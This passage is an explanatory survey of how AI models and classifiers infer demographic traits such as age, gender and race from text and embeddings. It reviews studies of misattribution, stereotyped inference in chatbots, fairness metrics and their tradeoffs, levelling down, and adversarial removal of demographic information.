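A model that associates formal writing with age may overestimate the age of a 17-year-old who writes formally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested this with three handwritten exam answers about happiness. A 17-year-old boy wrote the most abstract and cautious answer. A 28-year-old woman described a feeling of warmth and listed what she owned, and a 45-year-old man joked about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the answers to the labels "17, male", "28, female" and "45, male". Each label applied to one answer, so naming the most common group couldn't help, and random matching would be right a third of the time on average.

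| Model | Answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 88% |

DeepSeek usually mistook the teenager for someone older, matching the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman in 25 of 42 sessions and to the 45-year-old man in 13. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify errors. Across the matching tests, Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini tended to be more confident when they were wrong, and only Claude was slightly more confident when it was right. A service that sent low-confidence guesses to a human reviewer would therefore miss many errors.

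Telling the models that the answers came from a community-college biology exam lowered Claude's accuracy from 94% to 69%. It also led GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse more often, and 12 of the 15 sessions in which that model refused included this context. A reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

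Lee concludes that several models confuse how formally someone writes with who that person is. This is plausible, but the study can't show that the models give formality too much weight. If most formal answers come from adults, guessing that a formal answer came from an adult is usually right, but Lee chose texts for which that guess is wrong. The labels also combine age with gender, so a model might have attributed the teenager's answer to the woman because its tone seemed female. Claude's success does show that the three texts contained enough clues to be matched correctly.

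When the models had to estimate the teenager's age without a list of labels, accuracy fell to 26% for Claude and zero for the three weakest models. A single-number estimate counted as correct only if it was within three years of 17, so guesses of 21 and 45 were both scored as wrong. Lee presents the work as a case study and doesn't estimate how often models misjudge age in general or compare their estimates with people's.

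### Naming the wrong author

Some systems predict which individual wrote a text, and platforms can use them to find a banned user's new account. They turn the disputed text and each known author's writing into lists of numbers, then look for the author whose list is closest to the text's. Wrong matches can be more common for some demographic groups than for others, even when nobody is trying to predict a demographic trait.

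Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested authorship attribution on Reddit users who displayed their gender, birth year or native language next to their usernames. The classifier used logistic regression on hand-made measurements of writing style instead of learned embeddings. It was trained on about 5,000 words from each of 4, 8 or 16 suspects and then predicted which of them had written new comments.

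When the true author was among the suspects, the researchers found no significant difference in how often the classifier misidentified members of different groups. They also concluded that the mix of suspects had no influence on accuracy, but their figures for age don't support this. With 16 suspects, accuracy fell by 0.01, after rounding, for each member of Generation X who replaced a member of Generation Z. The unrounded figure must be at least 0.005, so accuracy would be at least 8 percentage points lower for a group made up only of Generation X than for one made up only of Generation Z. The mix of ages accounted for 19% of the variation in accuracy, while the mix of genders or native languages accounted for very little in most comparisons.

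The clearest bias appeared when Wyss and Overdorf removed the true author from the list of suspects, so that every answer was wrong. The classifier tended to pick someone from the true author's group. It attributed women's comments mostly to other women, and men's comments mostly to other men. With 8 or 16 suspects, it also tended to pick someone of the same generation. Among people writing in English as a second language, the tendency was stronger when all of them had the same native language.

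This second test is closer to how platforms would use the system, because they rarely know whether the culprit is on the list. If a banned user is a native Polish speaker, for example, other native Polish speakers may face more false accusations than everyone else. An audit that always included the true author on the list wouldn't detect this disparity.

The position of an author's embedding can also affect the risk. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, counted how often each author appeared among the top k suspects for texts by randomly chosen authors. Their index is

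MAUIₖ = Σⱼ max(0, cⱼ − E) / (k × (N − E))

where cⱼ is the number of times author j appears in the top k, E is the number expected if the ranking were random, and N is the number of searches. It reaches 1 if the same k people appear in every search.

Researchers tested five embedding models on Reddit users, bloggers and writers of fan fiction. At the extreme, one Reddit user appeared in the top ten 39 times as often as expected. More accurate models weren't necessarily fairer. LUAR, a model trained to recognise authors, placed the right blogger in the top eight 97% of the time, but 821 of the 9,000 bloggers appeared in its top ten more than twice as often as expected. Wegmann, a model trained to represent style, found the right blogger only 45% of the time, but 496 bloggers appeared in its top ten that often.

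A random ranking would also score above zero on the index, because some authors would appear more often than others by chance. Small differences in the index are therefore hard to interpret, but chance can't explain a ratio of 39.

The people at greatest risk had embeddings close to the average of all authors, which simple geometry explains. If every vector has length 1, the similarity between an author a and a text q is a · q. Averaged over all texts, this equals a · q̄, where q̄ is the average text vector. An author whose vector points towards q̄ is therefore more similar to texts in general.

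If one group's members lie closer to the average than another's, they will attract more false suspicion. People with unusual styles are at greater risk of being correctly identified, since Alipoormolabashi and colleagues found that authors far from the average were generally easier to identify from their own texts. The researchers didn't use the bloggers' reported ages and genders, although these were available, so their results can't show which demographic groups face either risk.

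### Traits expressed differently in different groups

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of equal numbers of Black and White people. Frequent use of "I", a well-known marker of depression, was associated with depression among the White participants but not among the Black participants.

According to the trade magazine MM+M, models based on established markers of depression were more than three times less predictive for Black users. Performance remained poor even when the researchers trained a model on posts by Black users, which is evidence against the most obvious explanation, that the model did poorly because it was trained on other people's posts. A summary by the US National Institutes of Health, *Mining social media to learn how race influences depression descriptions*, calls for more inclusive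 datasets. More data would help if Black users' posts contain other markers of depression that the sample was too small to reveal, but not if the posts contain no usable signal.

If a score contains no information about depression in one group, changing the threshold can't make it useful for that group. Depressed and non-depressed members are equally likely to exceed any threshold, so finding 70% of those who are depressed would mean wrongly flagging 70% of those who aren't.

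De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the failure to find these markers in Black users' posts may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Posts are public, many people regard mental illness as taboo, and Black users may have additional reasons to avoid the subject, including racism. If so, the markers might appear in private conversations. The original study covered only two racial groups and one platform, so it can't settle the question.

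This finding appears to have no published replication. A later psychology paper, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, describes it as emerging evidence and cites it as a reason for further research, but doesn't repeat the test. The finding is a good reason to test a predictor separately for each group, though it is weak evidence for any general claim about how Black people express depression.

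### What a chatbot infers about its user

A chatbot can infer a user's traits without producing an explicit label. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) examined whether stereotyped topics change these inferences. It used 14,000 conversations generated from templates, each with an introduction and six further messages.

| What the user states about themselves | What the user then talks about |
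|---|---|
| Nothing | Neutral topics, such as bread or watching films |
| Nothing | Topics stereotypically linked to one group |
| A demographic group | Neutral topics |
| A demographic group | Topics stereotypically linked to a different group |

The stereotyped topics included miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The researchers tested three open-weight models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) on age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. To measure what each model inferred about the user, they inserted an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and applied a probe to the model's internal vectors. They had trained the probe on the introductions, with one class for each group and another for "no information". They also measured the surprisal of each group's name, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that name.

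When users didn't state their identity, stereotyped topics had large effects on the probes' labels. After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe labelled Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. These aren't error rates, because the simulated users had no true race. The unfinished sentence also prompts the model to guess, so it might not have done so otherwise. The probes weren't reliable on every attribute either. After neutral conversations, those for Gemma and Llama drifted towards labelling the user a child.

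Users who state their identity provide a better test, because a liking for beer may be weak evidence of someone's gender but is no longer useful once they have said what it is. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stating an identity reduced the influence of stereotypes but didn't eliminate it. Stereotypes affected Gemma the most. When users introduced themselves as White or non-binary, or talked about stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Llama's probe usually predicted the stated identity, but still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

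Group sizes can't explain these errors, because the neutral and stereotyped conversations stated the same identity and differed only in topic. Forgetting accounts for part of the errors. Over six neutral messages, the accuracy of OLMo's age probe fell to 67%, although Llama's probes stayed above 90% for every attribute. Comparing neutral and stereotyped conversations separates the effect of the topic from this general loss of accuracy.

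Direct questions revealed little of this stereotyping, while indirect questions revealed more. When users had stated no identity and asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when asked for a story about the user's own culture after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. When the user's stated gender differed from the stereotyped one, the share of Gemma's answers to indirect questions that mentioned the stereotyped gender was 8 to 26 percentage points higher than after neutral conversations.

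The researchers then tried to correct the models by steering, which means changing their internal vectors while they write. If h is an internal vector and w is the probe's list of weights for the desired group, steering replaces h with

h′ = h + N·w

where N sets the strength. This raises the probe's score for that group by N times the squared length of w, so a test with the same probe would prove little. The researchers used surprisal and the chatbot's answers instead.

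Steering towards the stated group worked well. By the end of the conversation, that group was the most probable in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. The models also mentioned it more often in their answers. When N was too large, the text deteriorated until the answer consisted only of the group's name.

Steering towards "no information" mostly failed for users who had not stated their demographic traits. Some stereotyped groups became less probable, as measured by surprisal, but the answers to indirect questions mentioned those groups even more often. The method can therefore help a chatbot respect what users have said about their traits, but it can't yet stop it from guessing when they haven't said anything about them. The conversations were artificial and the stereotypes came largely from the United States, so the size of the effects in real conversations is unknown.

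### Whether inferred identity affects the answers

Even a clear picture of the user may have little influence on what a model writes. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined this using Mistral-7B, a small language model, and Pew Research Center opinion surveys. The study described 169 groups to the model, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and compared its predicted answers with real answers from each group.

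In some parts of the network, the distances between the model's internal vectors for different groups matched the differences in the groups' survey answers fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.63 after correcting for the choice of the best location. The match was weaker for groups defined partly by race, especially for combinations of race and religion.

This map had little effect on the model's answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their total error. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, but changing the age in the prompt moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points. For a version of the model trained to follow instructions, replacing the identity moved the predictions by 3.9% of their error.

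Robbani also copied internal signals from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, to test whether the answer would move towards the second group's real opinions. Of the six types of group tested at the layer chosen in advance, only combinations of race and political ideology showed an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, although the model's internal representation of these groups was among the weakest. A trait can therefore have some influence on a model's answers even when it is poorly represented, and can be easy to read from the model without influencing them.

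These results are compatible with the chatbot experiments because the tasks differ. The model's guess about the user is relevant to a request for a story about the user's culture, but may not be relevant to a multiple-choice question about opinions. Robbani also stated each identity in the prompt instead of having the model infer it, and ran the copying experiments on only one small model.

A model may also treat groups unequally without using their identity. In their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude and Gemini to recommend 10 of 100 posts. The models favoured news and social issues, which made up 49% of the posts by people aged 65 and over but 15% of those by people aged 18 to 24. When the prompt contained only the posts' text, the share of older authors was 3.5 percentage points higher among the recommended posts than among the rest, while the share of Black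 authors was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Adding each author's demographics to a prompt that already included likes and follower counts had little effect on the recommendations.

When the researchers controlled for differences in topic, length, tone and other measured features, the typical association between a demographic group and being recommended shrank by about a third. The remaining association may reflect features of language that the researchers didn't measure, or guesses the models made about the writers but didn't report.

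## What equal error rates cost in accuracy

Many of the predictors described so far miss members of some groups much more often than members of others. An engineer can make these error rates equal, usually by changing the thresholds that turn scores into labels, but this can make the labels less accurate overall and less reliable for one of the groups. Part of this tradeoff is arithmetic and affects almost every imperfect predictor. The rest depends on the data, and better data can remove it.

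### Why the measures conflict

Predictive parity compares groups by precision, the share of positive labels that are correct. In a group of N people with base rate p, a predictor gives the label correctly to p × TPR × N people and wrongly to (1 − p) × FPR × N people, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The ratio of wrong to correct labels is also (1 − precision) / precision. Combining the two expressions gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017) uses in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

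FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

If a predictor has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them have to differ. In the shopper example, 30% of women and 45% of men are aged 25 to 34. A predictor with 63% precision and 80% recall for both groups would have a false positive rate of 20% for women and 38% for men. If its error rates were equal instead, with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate for both groups, its precision would be 63% for women and 77% for men.

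Chouldechova applied the identity to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. The tool's precision was about the same for both groups, so its error rates had to differ. With equal recall, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found that the actual rate was nearly twice as high and called the tool biased, while the tool's developer pointed to the equal precision, and both measurements were correct.

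The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the predictor produces no false positives. In the second case, both sides of the identity are zero whatever the base rate, so precision, recall and false positive rates can each be equal across groups even if the predictor misses many people who have the trait.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose that scores are calibrated in each group, that people with the trait have the same average score y in both groups, and that people without it have the same average score x. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

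p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

Two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of these cases.

Equal error rates also conflict with statistical parity when groups have different base rates. The share of a group that receives the label is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates, their shares differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The shares are therefore equal only if people with and without the trait are equally likely to receive the label, in which case the label contains no information about the trait.

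*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a more general result: when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and a generalised form of calibration. It also proves that passing a finite list of such tests never guarantees fairness, because each test compares one average between the groups, and groups can match on every listed average but differ on another.

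*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that an institution can overcome the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision by changing the stakes of the classification, if people respond to the change. This might work for loan repayment, but people can't change their age or ethnicity in response to a classifier.

### The price in the two-group example

In the earlier two-group example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a trait. Among people with the trait, the individual score x has the same distribution in both groups, and the same is true among people without it. Equal recall therefore requires the same threshold for both groups, and the most accurate common threshold is zero. The table compares this rule with three others, assuming the groups are the same size. Each pair of figures lists group A first.

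| Rule | Thresholds | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Share who receive the label | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | −1.39, +1.39 | 97%, 19% | 81%, 3% | 83%, 61% | 94%, 6% | 81.4% |
| Equal precision | −1.39, +2.64 | 97%, 2% | 81%, 0.1% | 83%, 83% | 94%, 0.4% | 80.8% |
| Equal error rates | 0, 0 | 69%, 69% | 31%, 31% | 90%, 36% | 61%, 39% | 69.1% |
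| Statistical parity | +0.32, −0.32 | 57%, 79% | 21%, 43% | 92%, 32% | 50%, 50% | 61.7% |

Equalizing the error rates lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. The adjusted predictor is less accurate than the earlier rule that ignored x, which was right 80% of the time. Among 1,000 members of group B, it now finds 138 people with the trait instead of 38, but it wrongly labels 247 people as having it instead of 24. Among 1,000 members of group A, it wrongly labels 62 people as having the trait instead of 162, but it misses 247 people with the trait instead of 24. The gap in precision between the groups grows from 21 to 54 percentage points.

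Requiring equal precision lowers accuracy by less than one point, but the predictor then finds only 2% of the people with the trait in group B. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that a rule works well for both groups.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how accuracy is measured. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rises from 58% to 69% in each group when the error rates become equal. A predictor can raise its ordinary accuracy, but not its balanced accuracy, by guessing what is common in a person's group.

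A common threshold on x applies the same cutoff to both groups, but that cutoff corresponds to a different probability of having the trait in each group. At x = 0, a member of group A has an 80% chance of having the trait and a member of group B has a 20% chance. The rule therefore gives the label to someone in group B who has a 25% chance of having the trait but withholds it from someone in group A who has a 75% chance.

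Hardt and colleagues give two interpretations of such a case, both consistent with the same error counts. In one, the most accurate score combines evidence about the individual with the person's group, so equalising the error rates removes a form of profiling. In the other, the score is something like wealth, which affects the outcome directly, and equalising the error rates means adjusting people's scores according to their group.

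### Adjusting the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues' method changes a predictor's output without retraining the predictor. For each group, an engineer plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, which gives the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for every group, so one threshold per group is enough. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate, but the curves may not meet at a useful point.

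Randomised decisions solve this problem. The engineer can reach points below a group's curve by applying one threshold to randomly chosen members of the group and another to the rest. If one group's curve is below the others everywhere, the method makes predictions for the other groups worse until their error rates match that group's.

The shopper predictor has equal false positive rates for women and men, but its recall is 80% for women and 60% for men. If only its labels are available, the most accurate way to achieve equalised odds is to keep each woman's "25 to 34" label with 73% probability and give the label to a random 7% of the other women. This lowers recall for women to 60% and leaves their false positive rate unchanged. Accuracy for women falls from 80% to 74%, and no man's label changes.

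Under such a rule, two women with identical purchases can receive different labels. That may be tolerable in advertising, but Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, consider random corrections ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

The method also requires each person's group at prediction time. A service that predicts age may not know its users' gender. If gender is both the target trait and the group attribute, the method is useless, because a service that knew a user's gender wouldn't need to predict it.

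Hardt and colleagues estimated how fairness requirements would affect a lender's profit, using 301,536 American credit scores and four racial groups. The lender would keep 99.3% of its maximum profit with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under statistical parity. Equal opportunity reduced profit less than equalised odds because the lender could still benefit from its more accurate scores for White applicants. In the two-group example, the two requirements reduce accuracy by the same amount because x is equally informative in both groups. The credit figures measure profit and assume that a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as a missed good one, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost.

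The researchers see an advantage in having the company bear the loss of accuracy, because the company can reduce that loss by investing in better predictions and the poorly predicted group can't.

### A lower limit on error under statistical parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, if a predictor satisfies statistical parity, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

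error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

Each wrong label changes the number of people in a group who receive the label by one, so the share who receive it can differ from the group's base rate by at most the group's error rate. Under statistical parity, both groups have the same share q. The distance from p_A to q is therefore at most the error rate in A, and the distance from q to p_B is at most the error rate in B. These distances add up to at least the difference between p_A and p_B, so the two error rates must as well.

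In the two-group example, the groups' error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 30% or more, and overall accuracy can't exceed 70%. That limit would apply even if x revealed the trait perfectly. The best rule in the table reaches only 61.7% because x is an imperfect predictor of the trait.

If a predictor satisfies statistical parity only approximately, the minimum sum of the errors falls by the gap between groups in the share of people who receive the label. If that gap were 10 points, the errors in the example would have to add up to at least 50 points.

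This limit does not always force a loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon tested neural networks that predict from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. Under statistical parity, the error rates for men and women would have to add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, but an ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5.

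They then trained networks with a penalty whenever a second network could identify gender from their internal vectors. One penalty reduced the gap in positive predictions between men and women from 18.9 points to 3.2, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap by another 0.4 points and raised the error to 20.1%.

### Gaps that better data can close

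The calculations above take the predictor's information as given. Chen and colleagues instead divide each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Bias is the error that remains because the type of model can't represent the right pattern, and variance is the error that comes from having learned from one limited sample of people rather than another. The gap between two groups is then

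gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Noise falls only if the service measures something new about people. If the noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalize expected errors only by adding bias or variance to one group's predictions. Threshold adjustment with random decisions is a deliberate way to do this.

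Suppose that a group's error rate is 20% plus 2/√n, where n is its number of training examples. A group with 10,000 examples has an error rate of 22%, and a group with 400 has 30%. Increasing the smaller group to 10,000 examples would close the gap and make the predictor more accurate. If the smaller group's error rate were instead 25% plus 2/√n, a gap of five points would remain after the increase.

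Chen and colleagues estimated curves of this kind from real data. Their income model missed different shares of high earners among women and men, and this gap fell by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in this rate and 8 in the false positive rate.

They also predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and their analysis suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the difference. When they predicted hospital deaths from clinical notes, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. They suggested collecting more data or new variables for cancer patients.

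In preliminary tests, training a separate classifier for each group raised error rates for both groups, because each classifier had fewer examples and couldn't learn from the other group's data.

Some companies have made their predictors both fairer and more accurate. After outside researchers found that IBM's software for classifying gender from faces performed poorly on dark-skinned women, IBM trained a new system on more representative data and reportedly cut the error rate for these women almost tenfold (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook, *Fairness On The Ground*, 2021). *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites other studies in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data.

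It is hard to know in advance how much better data would narrow a gap in error rates. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that the best possible predictor is usually unknown, so researchers often can't measure noise or bias directly. They can estimate variance more easily by training models on many different samples and comparing the predictions. Before trading accuracy for equal error rates, an engineer can therefore check whether the gap is still shrinking as the training set grows.

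### When the labels are wrong

Measured accuracy is agreement with the recorded labels, which can be wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose 50 of 100 people in a group have a trait they have reason to hide, and 30 of the 50 deny it in a survey. The recorded base rate is then 20%. A predictor that classified all 100 people correctly would appear to be 70% accurate, while one that gave nobody the label would appear to be 80% accurate. Switching from the second predictor to the first would appear to lower accuracy by ten points, even though it would correct every error.

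Wrong labels also distort the comparison of error rates. The perfect predictor in this example would appear to have a false positive rate of 30 in 80, or 38%, and an engineer who tried to lower it would make the predictor worse. Bakalar and colleagues point out that both equalised odds and calibration assume correct labels. Methods for repairing biased labels need assumptions of their own, such as what the true base rate is in each group, and these may be just as hard to check.

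### Costs in recent tests

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied threshold adjustment to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The models predicted outcomes including income, loan default, reoffending and passing the bar exam. Narla measured how much accuracy the models lost when they had to satisfy statistical parity in the five of eight evaluations that allowed it.

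| Prediction | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) and income | 3.5 or less |
| Use of health care | 7.1 to 13.3 |
| Bar exam, random forest | 1.0 |
| Bar exam, logistic regression | 14.8 |
| Bar exam, gradient boosting | 15.9 |

The three bar exam models used the same data, and adjustment reduced the gap between racial groups by 96% to 97% in each. How much accuracy is lost can therefore depend heavily on the model. In one of the COMPAS tests, accuracy rose slightly.

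These figures probably overstate the accuracy lost to fairness in some cases. The original models used an ordinary threshold, while the adjusted ones used thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy. As the two-group example shows, a rule can raise balanced accuracy while lowering ordinary accuracy. Narla acknowledges that the study didn't test the change in thresholds separately, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the fairness requirement.

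Adjustment also didn't always reduce the gap. It did in 9 of the 14 combinations where the gap originally exceeded 20 points, but it widened the gap in 3 of the 4 where it was below 5 points. Four of the five failures with large gaps disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. The fifth disappeared when the thresholds came from data that the model hadn't trained on. An engineer should therefore check whether a gap is large and reliably measured before correcting it.

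### Levelling down

An engineer can equalise the shopper predictor's recall in two simple ways. The first is to raise men's recall to 80% by giving the "25 to 34" label to a random half of the men who don't have it, which lowers overall accuracy from 76.4% to 71.2%. The second is to lower women's recall to 60% by removing the label from a random quarter of the women who have it, which lowers accuracy only to 74.9%. A method that minimises total errors would use the second option, which takes a correct label away from 36 women without giving one to any man.

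In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to levelling down, which means making predictions worse for one group without improving them for another. In cancer screening, for example, it would mean missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other. They argue that levelling down also shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and wastes an opportunity to help disadvantaged groups.

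Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum recall of 70%, the shopper predictor would have to identify more men but could leave women's labels alone. Overall accuracy would still fall, to 73.8% if the engineer assigned the extra labels at random, or by less if the engineer chose the men with the highest scores.

Levelling down also occurs in practice. In tests on three datasets, Smola and Smola measured how informative predictions were by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Requiring exactly equal error rates did not make predictions less informative about the harder-to-predict group, but it prevented them from being more informative about the easier group.

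In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found that many fairness methods for image classifiers reduced accuracy for every group. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its errors on them are close to zero in all groups, and requiring equal errors on those images changes little. The accuracy gap between groups appears on new images and comes mainly from variance. The methods narrowed this gap by reducing accuracy most for the group where it was highest. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-off group, which they improved by generating more varied training images for that group.

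A logistic regression trained on frozen user embeddings usually can't fit its training data that closely, so this problem is more likely when a company retrains the whole network than when it trains only a small classifier.

Levelling down can go unnoticed when groups are compared only by a ratio. In one of Narla's lending tests, the original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. Adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, nearly equal, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in all four income groups, twice the share who actually did. Part of this increase may again come from the switch to balanced accuracy.

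### When better prediction means more exposure

The case against levelling down depends on people benefiting from correct predictions. They usually benefit from a correct cancer test, but often not from a system that correctly infers a trait they want to hide, such as pregnancy. If such a system often misses the trait in one group, members of that group have some protection.

Suppose the trait in the two-group example could put people in danger if exposed. With equal error rates, the predictor correctly exposes 100 more people per 1,000 in group B and wrongly labels 223 more as having the trait. In group A, it correctly exposes 223 fewer and wrongly labels 100 fewer. By this measure, the change improves fairness, but members of group B would have good reason to prefer the original predictor.

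Better data would reduce the number of wrong labels, but it would also correctly reveal the traits of even more people. Collecting the data can also intrude on privacy, because the service needs more records of behaviour and more confirmed traits from the group it has the least data on. Bakalar and colleagues note that after face classification software improved, research turned to ethical problems with the task itself, which remain even when the software is accurate for many groups.

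The objection is weaker when people want the correct label. For example, an adult whom a service mistakes for a minor gains no protection from the error. Whether people want the correct label can also depend on the setting. A pregnant woman may welcome relevant offers on her own phone but not on a device she shares with her family. Error rates are the same in both situations, so a service has to ask whether people want it to know a trait before it tries to predict that trait equally well for every group.

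## Removing demographic information from embeddings

A service may not want its models to use gender, or may not want anyone who obtains its embeddings to infer it. The podcast study found that leaving gender out of the inputs isn't enough. Two families of methods try to remove such information from embeddings. Adversarial training changes how a model learns embeddings so that the attribute is hard to infer from them. Concept erasure edits the finished embeddings without changing the model. To use either method, the service must know the true group of at least some users.

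### Adversarial training

Adversarial training sets two networks against each other. An encoder h turns a user's data x into an embedding, from which a task network c predicts the target y. An adversary a tries to predict the group attribute z from the same embedding. L is the prediction loss, which grows as predictions get worse. The training objectives, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, set them out, are:

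- the adversary minimises L(a(h(x)), z)
- the encoder and the task network minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z)

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary's error rises, and λ sets the size of this effect. All three parts train at once. A "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary passes the embedding on unchanged but multiplies the corrections that flow back to the encoder by −λ, which trains the encoder to make the attribute harder to predict from the embedding.

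Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, applied this to a film recommender that learns one vector p for each user. Each training step changes the vector as follows, where α is the step size:

p ← p − α [ gradient of the recommendation loss − λ × gradient of the gender and age losses ]

They used about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. To test the recommender, they held back the last film each person watched and counted how often it appeared among the top ten recommendations. They then trained probes to predict each person's gender and which of seven age bands they belonged to from the user vectors.

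| | Gender correct | Age band correct | Last film in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the largest group | 71.7% | 34.7% | |
| Ordinary training, 50 numbers per user | 77.8% | 44.9% | 2.65% |
| Ordinary training, 10 numbers per user | 77.0% | 41.3% | 3.05% |
| Adversarial training, 10 numbers, λ = 0.1 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 2.88% |
| Adversarial training, 50 numbers, λ = 1 | 86.0% | 70.3% | 2.22% |

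With 10 numbers per user and λ = 0.1, the probes did no better than always guessing the largest group. The recommender seemed to perform almost as well as before, but the test measured this poorly. The two figures for 10 numbers per user correspond to about 184 and 174 users, a difference that could be due to chance.

The privacy result is also weaker than it looks. Because 71.7% of the users were men, weak evidence that a user is a woman could remain in the vectors without changing a probe's predictions, and so without raising its accuracy. Resheff and colleagues tried several other classifiers on one set of 10-number vectors, and none beat the baseline by more than a tenth of a point, but they measured all of them by accuracy. Using MovieLens ratings, Vassøy and colleagues could still predict demographics with an AUC of about 0.6 from embeddings trained to hide them.

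In the last row of the table, both traits are much easier to predict after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Resheff and colleagues suspect that a high λ made training unstable. The objective itself may also contribute. If a trait has two equally common values and the adversary has no information about it, the adversary gives each value a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If it gives the true value only 10%, its loss is 2.3, so the objective rewards the encoder more for causing confident wrong predictions than for removing the trait. But an embedding that reliably causes wrong predictions still contains the trait, and a new probe can learn to reverse those predictions.

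Resheff and colleagues also offer a proof that a good recommender must reveal any relevant trait. The proof holds only if the predictions contain more information about users' choices than the uncertainty that remains once the trait is known. If a choice has one bit of uncertainty and gender removes 0.05 bits of it, the predictions would have to supply more than 0.95 bits. Few recommenders come close to that, so the proof doesn't show whether a real one can hide gender.

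### What a fresh probe can recover

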